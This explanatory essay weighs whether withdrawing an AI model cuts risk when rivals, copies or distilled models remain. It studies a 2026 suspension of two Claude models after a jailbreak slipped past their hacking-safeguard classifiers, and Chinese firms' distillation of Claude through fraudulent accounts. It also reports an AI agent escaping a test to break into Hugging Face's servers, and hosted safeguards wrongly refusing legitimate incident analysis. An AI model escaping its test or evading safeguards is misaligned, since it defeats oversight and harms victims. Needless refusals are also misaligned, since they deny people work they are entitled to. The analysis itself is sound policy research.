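# Does withdrawing an AI model reduce risk when copies of it, or of its abilities, remain?

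## What a withdrawal removes and what it leaves in place

Withdrawing an AI model means no longer supplying it or providing access to it. A developer may do this after finding a fault, a website may take down a model file it stores, and a government may order either. In June 2026, for example, a US export control order led Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected partly on the grounds that other models on the market already had the ability in question.

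That objection applies in some form to almost any withdrawal of an AI model. A withdrawal removes one source of an ability, but the same or a similar ability is usually available elsewhere, so the withdrawal is only partial. How much risk it removes depends on who was using that source, where they go next, and how much harm they can do there.

### Hosted models and downloadable models

An AI model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The developer sets these weights by training the model on large amounts of example data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who has a copy. Very few people will ever train a leading model themselves, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International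 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

People commonly access a capable model in one of two ways. They can use a hosted model, which runs on someone else's servers, through an app or a programming interface. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone may also download, run and modify them; this is called an open-weight model.

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's machines, so the host can record requests, look for patterns of abuse, screen inputs and outputs, ban accounts, patch its filters when someone gets around them, and, as a last resort, switch the model off. Zhang (2026) lists much the same powers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and observes that a developer who publishes weights gives all of them up.

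A downloaded copy runs on the user's own or rented computers, so the developer does not see the requests. If the developer ships a separate filter program with the weights, the user can leave it out. The effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, are part of the weights, but users can remove them with further training. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that even training methods meant to resist such tampering fail within minutes when the model is trained on a few dozen examples.

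In practice, control over hosted and open-weight models is not sharply different. Users of hosted models find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, and some hosts let customers retrain a model through the programming interface, which can undo its refusals. Many people who use open-weight models, for their part, rent access from a hosting company instead of downloading the model themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that such companies know which models they run, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration added in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that large and heavily used models are the most likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well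 a takedown request can work.

### Withdrawal and recall

A withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also retrieves or disables copies already supplied, and European Union law makes much the same distinction. The distinction hardly matters for a model that only ever ran on its maker's servers, because no customer held a copy. Anthropic's wording was therefore accurate enough when it protested against "recalling a commercial model".

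The publisher of an open-weight model can delete the file from its own page, and sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove it from theirs. Neither can delete the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA describes as built to escape control by any one party. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one.

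Deleting the file can still slow the spread of a harmful model, according to the researchers at AISI. They suggested that developers also release a safer replacement, so that the old version falls out of use sooner.

### Four routes by which an ability persists

Even a complete recall takes away only a model. The ability that people used it for can persist in four ways.

The most obvious thing a withdrawal leaves in place is a rival model with similar abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones on tests of hacking skill. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. An open-weight equal therefore probably exists for a year-old model that a host withdraws, at least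 at hacking. There may be no equal to a host's newest model for a while, since AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

When an open-weight model is withdrawn, downloaded copies remain, and so do derivatives, which are models people have made by modifying its weights. They may have trained it further on new data, merged it with another model, or compressed it to fit cheaper hardware. Copies of a hosted model could also remain if someone had stolen its weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025.

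Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without using its weights. Someone asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. They need access to the original model only while collecting the answers, so cutting off access afterwards leaves the new model intact.

Users also keep what they have learned from a model after it is withdrawn. Someone who used it to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw, and still has any program the model wrote to exploit it.

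Withdrawing a model early leaves less behind, because people have had less time to download it, collect its outputs and learn from it. But even an early withdrawal doesn't stop a rival developer who was building a similar model anyway.

### Marginal risk

The total danger is a poor guide to what should be done about a model if much of that danger would exist without it. Kapoor and colleagues made this argument in February 2024, during a dispute over whether developers should publish model weights. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase society's risk from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. In one of their examples, an open language model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The same information is already on the public internet, so the answer alone is not evidence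 that the model has added to the risk.

To estimate marginal risk for one kind of misuse, they proposed six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, over and above the existing risk and given those defences.
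5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new, since defences change in response to threats.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In their own two trial runs, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to a particular person, and non-experts can then use the result far more easily than Photoshop. The judgment about security flaws reflects the models of its time. By 2026 AISI was testing open-weight models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and GLM-5.2 got as far into it as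 a leading closed model from the previous November.

NTIA adopted the concept of marginal risk in July 2024, in a report that a presidential order had required. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology (including smaller AI models), and additional to the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA's reason for the last condition was that restrictions work best on models not yet widely released, because weights are hard to "un-release". More recently, Tse and colleagues have used marginal risk to decide how much testing a new open-weight model needs, with the heaviest scrutiny for releases that surpass the best closed models.

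Official sources that use the concept of marginal risk have also warned about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that marginal risk is hard to estimate in practice, and that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can together greatly increase total risk. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

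### Turning the question round

All of this work asks what a release adds. A withdrawal calls for the opposite comparison, and the method allows it, since Kapoor and colleagues say that analysts may measure against other baselines, including hypothetical ones. Let "the copies" stand for everything that persists by the four routes. Then:

*benefit of withdrawal = risk with the hosted model and the copies − risk with the copies alone, after users have moved*

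The benefit of withdrawing a model can be much smaller than the marginal risk of releasing it. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do something no other public model can. The marginal risk of that release may be high. If the developer deletes the file a month later, the benefit may still be close to zero, because people who downloaded the weights during that month can keep their copies. The risk and the benefit are much closer for a hosted model with no rivals, if its developer shuts it down before anyone has distilled it.

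When a hosted service closes, some of the people misusing it give up, and others move to another model, which economists would call displacement. The harm this second group does there has to be subtracted from the benefit of ending misuse on the original service.

Withdrawing a model can even raise the risk if enough misusers switch to private copies and few give up. A host that watches its traffic may catch a misuser, close the account and learn what people are attempting, but the same person using a private copy meets no filter and leaves no record with the developer. Withdrawal also adds to the risk because people who were using the model to find and repair software flaws will repair fewer of them.

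Withdrawing several models together can also reduce risk even when withdrawing any one of them alone would not. Suppose two equally capable hosted models, A and B, would each serve every misuser just as well. Withdrawing only one achieves nothing, because the misusers go to the other, but withdrawing both removes the whole risk. The same reasoning applies to the warning about small releases that add up.

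### Two views of a leaky withdrawal

Supporters of partial withdrawals argue that a withdrawal can be worth making even if it doesn't stop everyone. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. If most misusers are in the lowest tier, much misuse depends on convenience, and many of these people will give up if an ability takes more money, time, skill or effort to get and use. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A hosted app, however, can make an ability available to hundreds of millions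 of people without requiring them to install or learn anything. For harms made up of many small acts, such as scams or abusive images, the total depends heavily on how many people make the effort. Supporters also argue that a withdrawal gives defenders time to prepare while the remaining copies catch up with the withdrawn model.

Sceptics begin with the harms where a single success is enough. Someone planning a serious cyberattack, or a weapon, has good reason to spend a few days finding a copy, and the same safety report accepts that motivated actors can still get one. The friction may not last either. Tse and colleagues explain that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone, so ordinary users need not do it themselves. Money is not much of an obstacle. AISI put the cost of one long run at a simulated network attack at about $85 with either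 of two closed Claude models, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. V4-Pro rarely refused, and the testers got past its refusals by asking again. If the dangerous few can switch this cheaply, the people a withdrawal hurts are ordinary customers, including defenders who were using the model to secure their own systems.

Neither side has much evidence on friction. AISI's figures are advertised prices for hosted access to open-weight models, and a hosting company could end that access too. A misuser who then had to run the weights privately would need the hardware and the skill to do so. Similarly, a stripped model could reach ordinary users, but it is unclear how many of them would look for one.

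Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about how much of the harm is done by people whom inconvenience would stop. That share may be large for degrading images made on impulse, but it is probably close to zero for an attack on a power grid. Stopping 999 casual users out of a thousand does little good if the remaining one was planning the attack. For cybercrime by moderately skilled people, the share is somewhere in between and is hardest to estimate.

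## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and both were available again within 19 days. Both models were hosted, and the dispute was mostly about what rival models could already do. The case is therefore a fairly clean test of the argument that withdrawing a model is pointless when other models offer the same ability.

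### Release, report and shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. It offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had an equally good tool. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that 12 American technology and financial firms joined first, and about 40 software companies followed.

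On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Classifiers were an important part of Fable's safeguards. These smaller AI systems check a conversation and block the main model's answer when the request looks like a harmful hacking task. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that got only slightly past them would get answers only to those requests.

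Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the safeguards within days and found a way of asking for help with code that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws anyway. In one case, the model also wrote a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about another matter with White House officials, who urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

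On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The requirement was imposed under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, while keeping its other models available.

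According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised two presidents, says in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that officials' "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included."

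Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the first concession by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5.

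On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. In exchange, according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. The version with fewer safeguards had come back first, to vetted users, which makes sense if the main worry was misuse by unvetted members of the public.

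### The substitute test

Anthropic argued from the first evening that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. During the suspension, it tested this claim and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic also tested eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

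Kimi K2.7 Code matters most here because its weights are public. A government can order an American company to switch off a hosted model, but that does not remove weights already published elsewhere. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 12 June, the day of the directive, so anyone with enough hardware could have had the same ability back by the weekend.

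Switching off Fable 5 therefore reduced the risk from this technique very little.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its post gives no success rates, so a weaker model may have needed many more attempts. But about 100 outside security professionals came to much the same view in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook (Kahn, 2026, in *Fortune*). They said that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi 2.7 could review code for flaws in a similar way.

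Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to read Amazon's report. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In her reading, the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary repair work on deliberately insecure code, and had then done further steps by hand. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could learn something from the repairs. But defenders need this kind of help, and Moussouris concluded that any attempt to fix this behavior "would only weaken the model for defense".

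The test covered only one finding, however, whereas the government had withdrawn a whole model. In the post reporting the test, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Kahn notes that Mythos could chain several flaws together into a complete attack on its own. It was also the first model to complete both of the simulated environments in which AISI tests hacking ability. Anthropic's eight-model comparison did not require models to do anything comparable. The open letter's signatories went beyond the test's results when they wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building exploits, a claim that conflicts with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.

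Switching Fable 5 off did almost nothing about the technique Amazon had found, but it temporarily kept anyone from finding and using a worse one. According to Anthropic, a universal jailbreak, which would unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, would have given its user an ability that no other model offered. Government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding one. But Anthropic wrote on 12 June that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and it was relying on its monitoring to catch whoever used one. The benefit of the shutdown therefore depended mainly on how likely someone was to find one within those few weeks, which the substitute test couldn't measure.

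### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's reasons on X on 13 June. According to his account, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner that both sides trusted had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then issued the order "reluctantly". He found the refusal inconsistent for a company that presented itself as putting safety first and had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious.

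If Anthropic and Moussouris described the bypass accurately, Sacks was probably wrong about how much it had opened up. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a more careful version of the argument that doesn't depend on this. It points out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk to release publicly. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. If people can easily get past those safeguards, releasing Fable 5 creates a foreseeable risk to national security, large enough that governments might intervene if another technology posed it.

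It was unclear how easily people could get past the safeguards. Amazon found a bypass within about two days of the launch, which was a reason for concern. But the bypass was narrow, and by Anthropic's account it reached only probably harmless requests that the company had blocked as a precaution. An official who heard about it on a Thursday night could not easily have told a narrow bypass from the first sign of a broad one. However, the government had helped to test the safeguards before launch, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the release date several times without hearing an objection.

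An administration official also answered the argument from substitutes directly, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Any model at that level, the official said, would have to go through the administration. This is coherent as a claim about whole models, but it fits badly with how the dispute began and ended. The dispute began with a finding that could be reproduced using models well below that bar, and the only technical fix Anthropic announced at the end was a patch for that finding. If officials feared what lay behind Fable's safeguards, a patch for one technique left most of that danger in place.

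Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which raised the prospect of distillation. Anthropic replied that nobody had mentioned this in the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, a dispute that Sacks said had nothing to do with the order. The officials' motives don't change how much risk the shutdown removed.

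### The rising baseline

A serious objection to defending a model by pointing to its substitutes is that every later developer can do the same. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. The next developer can point to Fable 5, and the one after that can point to all of these models. Each comparison may be honest, yet no developer would ever withdraw a model. If each release raised the total risk by a tenth, eight releases would more than double it, even if no single model was much more dangerous than those already available.

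*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that, with more models coming out every year, using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the same problem as a "boiling frog" scenario.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks already uses a baseline that changes over time. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

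A score of zero seems right for Log4Shell, since defenders can now find the flaw as easily as attackers can. But a jailbreak's score could also fall because a rival had published an open-weight model that finds flaws nobody has repaired yet. The jailbreak would then add little only because attackers were already well equipped. Anyone using a moving baseline therefore needs to ask why it moved. According to the 2025 safety report, better defences can keep marginal risk low even while models improve.

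The usual remedy is a fixed baseline. The same report advises companies and regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they compare marginal risks against it. Small increases then add up against that level until no further increase is acceptable. The administration's threshold at the level of Mythos works roughly this way, although the official who described it to Axios did not define it.

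A regulator can use a fixed threshold to determine that the total risk is too high, but not which withdrawal would reduce it. If ten equally capable models exceed the threshold, switching off one leaves the other nine available.

Much also depends on where the threshold is set. If it had been the ability to find ordinary flaws in code, the models in Anthropic's test would also have exceeded it, and defenders would have lost tools they use every day. If it had been the ability to carry out a complete and difficult attack without human help, Mythos 5 would have exceeded it, but few other models, if any, would have.

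Another reply is to act on all equivalent models at once. Jassy's worry about every leading developer's models suggests this approach, as does Anthropic's later request for regulation that applies equally to all of them. It could not have worked for the ability in Amazon's report, because the government would have had to take down Fable 5 and at least eight other models from three developers, one of which was a Chinese company that had just published its weights. Anthropic had complained that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, and in this case that was close to true.

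Collective action would have been much easier for any abilities that only Mythos 5 had, because it would have involved only one developer. It gets harder as rivals catch up, and mostly stops working once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. For hacking skills, that has recently taken months.

The 2025 recommendations also distinguish between hosted and open-weight models, which slightly helps Anthropic's case. They are especially firm that a developer should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with its own previous one. Leaving a hosted model up because rivals match it is a less serious mistake, since the host can still withdraw the model later. But some host has to withdraw first, and every host can decline for the reason Anthropic gave.

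The substitute test was a good argument against an emergency shutdown over one report, but it would be a weak argument for putting a model like Fable 5 on the market at all. Anthropic justified doing that by pointing to its safeguards, which it said made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". That standard also compares the model with whatever is already on sale, so the objection about the rising baseline applies to it as well.

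### What defenders and other users lost

The shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them to repair software. Scientific American reports that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148. These numbers suggest that a defender who has to fall back on an ordinary model finds fewer flaws, though the two searches may also have differed in effort.

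The critics of the shutdown seem to have argued both that other models were just as good and that defenders lost a lot by switching to them. These claims are hard to reconcile. If defenders lost a lot, then Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do things that other models couldn't, and attackers would have wanted those abilities too.

Most of the loss to defence probably came from withdrawing Mythos 5. Only vetted partners had access to it, so its withdrawal hurt defenders and took almost nothing from attackers, unless someone had gained unauthorised access. Fable 5 was publicly available, but its classifiers blocked so much security work that people in the field were joking about it on launch day.

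American partners began to get Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners on 30 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered from the loss. Swire thinks this also harms the United States, because its banks and companies depend on foreign partners and an attacker can enter through the weakest of them. Nobody knows how many flaws went unrepaired while partners lacked access.

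Ordinary customers could switch to another Claude model or to a competitor. The best figures on this come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a private study of its traffic, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of 9 to 15 June to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of Z.AI's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%.

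These changes had causes other than the shutdown. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable's price, and it would have won customers anyway. Anthropic's 20.7% was a peak that came with the launch of Fable 5, up from 19.1% the week before. Measured from that earlier level, its share fell by about 1.5 percentage points, on a service that makes switching easy. The zero for GLM is also doubtful, because the study's own daily counts give the older GLM-5.1 between 1% and 2% of the traffic. None of these figures separate misusers from other users.

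An incident in July shows more clearly why a defender might use an open-weight model. Between 9 and 13 July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers. The intruder was later found to be a combination of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's staff first sent the material to hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, within the company's systems.

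*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Fable 5 had been back for more than a week when the attack began, so the safeguards were to blame, not the suspension. The safeguards did not work as Anthropic intended, since the company lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that Fable's classifiers are not meant to block.

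When a model refuses a request, the effect on the user is much the same as if the model had been withdrawn. In this case GLM-5.2 was a good enough replacement, but attackers can download it too. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, though it said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Defenders who can afford the hardware to run their own model would also lose less in any future shutdown.

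### What the 19 days bought

The main technical result of the suspension was a new classifier, which Anthropic worked closely with the government to train to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the change can't have improved overall security very much.

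When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may also refuse, as Hugging Face's staff found with an Opus model. But passing requests to a weaker model protects the public only from what Fable 5 can do that the weaker model can't. Anthropic had found no such difference for the flaws in Amazon's report, which Opus 4.8 and other models could also find in the company's own test.

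The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that soon after 1 July some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about code and would not answer basic biology questions. Anthropic said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests. The biology refusals came from a separate classifier, which the company later narrowed. Anthropic explained that it had started with very broad blocking because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. A delay would also have inconvenienced legitimate users.

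Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, but this also hindered people doing ordinary repairs on their own code.

A shutdown can also give defenders time to prepare, but this one was badly arranged for that because defenders lost Mythos 5 too for the first two weeks. Some American defenders then had Mythos 5, the stronger version, while the public had neither version, but only from 26 June to 1 July. Those five days gave them little time to repair software.

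Anthropic could presumably have trained the same classifier with Fable 5 still online. Waiting for the classifier would have added little danger, since eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Sacks would answer that Anthropic had refused to fix anything until the government forced it to. A source familiar with the government's thinking similarly told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is right, government pressure led Anthropic to train the classifier, and a deadline of two weeks instead of 90 minutes might have had the same effect without taking the models away from anyone.

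## Distillation: cutting off access after a model's outputs have been copied

The White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If it was right, the June shutdown would have stopped the group from querying Mythos further, but not from training its own model on the answers it had already saved.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Someone who wants to pass on a skill collects prompts that call for it, sends them to the teacher and records the replies. The replies are most useful when they include the step-by-step reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. The distiller throws out poor examples and trains the student on the rest. In training, the student gets a prompt and the first part of the recorded reply, and predicts the next word or fragment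 of a word. Small changes to its weights then make the recorded continuation more probable. After many rounds, the student gives replies like the teacher's to new prompts.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and an outsider can do the same with someone else's hosted model.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest amount of data that would pass on skill at mathematical reasoning. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and recorded its reasoning and solutions. They picked 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model, on the worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

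DeepSeek used far more data. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model, R1, then distilled it into several smaller models, which it published. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, one of these, the same size as their own model, learned from 800,000 examples.

| Model | Examples used | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
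| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to reason for longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems, so s1 went from 8 correct answers to 15, or to 17 when the researchers added the word "Wait" each time it would otherwise have stopped. The teacher got 18. MATH500 is a larger set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of science questions at PhD level. The Qwen scores show how s1 performed before distillation. They are only the nearest comparison for DeepSeek's model, because DeepSeek trained a related Qwen model instead.

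Training on the thousand chosen examples gave 50% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for a thousand picked at random. Using all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is too close to 50% to count as an improvement. For a single skill, a small number of well-chosen examples can therefore produce most of the improvement. The researchers still had to collect far more than 1,000 replies, because they used the length of Gemini's reasoning to help choose among them. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct, so the student model seems to have learned a way of working through problems more than a set of right answers.

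### Style and ability

In a similar experiment two years earlier, described in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's replies to a broad mix of requests. Human raters judged about 70% of the trained models' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's lists, summaries and confident tone. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, they did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. The largest model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 20 to 15.

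Narrow imitation worked much better even then. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of that one test, and training on them raised the same student model's score from 20 to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT itself.

The later results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. Muennighoff and colleagues started from a much stronger student, which had already been trained on trillions of words, and they suspect that their thousand examples only activated an ability it already had. Gudibande and colleagues had taken nearly the same view, expecting imitation to fail where the student was much weaker than the teacher and to work easily where the two had equally good base models. Muennighoff and colleagues probably also had better training material, because they used long reasoning on hard problems, while the 2023 students had learned mainly from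 ordinary chat.

Copied answers are therefore most useful to someone who already has a strong model. Few people outside the large companies had one in 2023, but now anyone can download one.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Claude was therefore already unavailable to Chinese developers, and their behaviour gives some idea of how well it works to cut off one group of users while everyone else keeps access.

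Cutting off access has not worked well. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly to copy its skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic said the firms got access through resellers who ran large networks of accounts, and when it banned an account, a new one replaced it.

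The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September, are much larger.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
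| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| Z.AI | none reported | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The periods differ, so the table can't be used to rank the firms. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Z.AI, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved answers for training.

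Banning accounts barely slowed Alibaba. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cites an earlier Anthropic count of 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges in its later count came after 5 June.

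In September, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that six Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024. Besides Claude, the agencies name versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as sources, and they say that Z.AI alone took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

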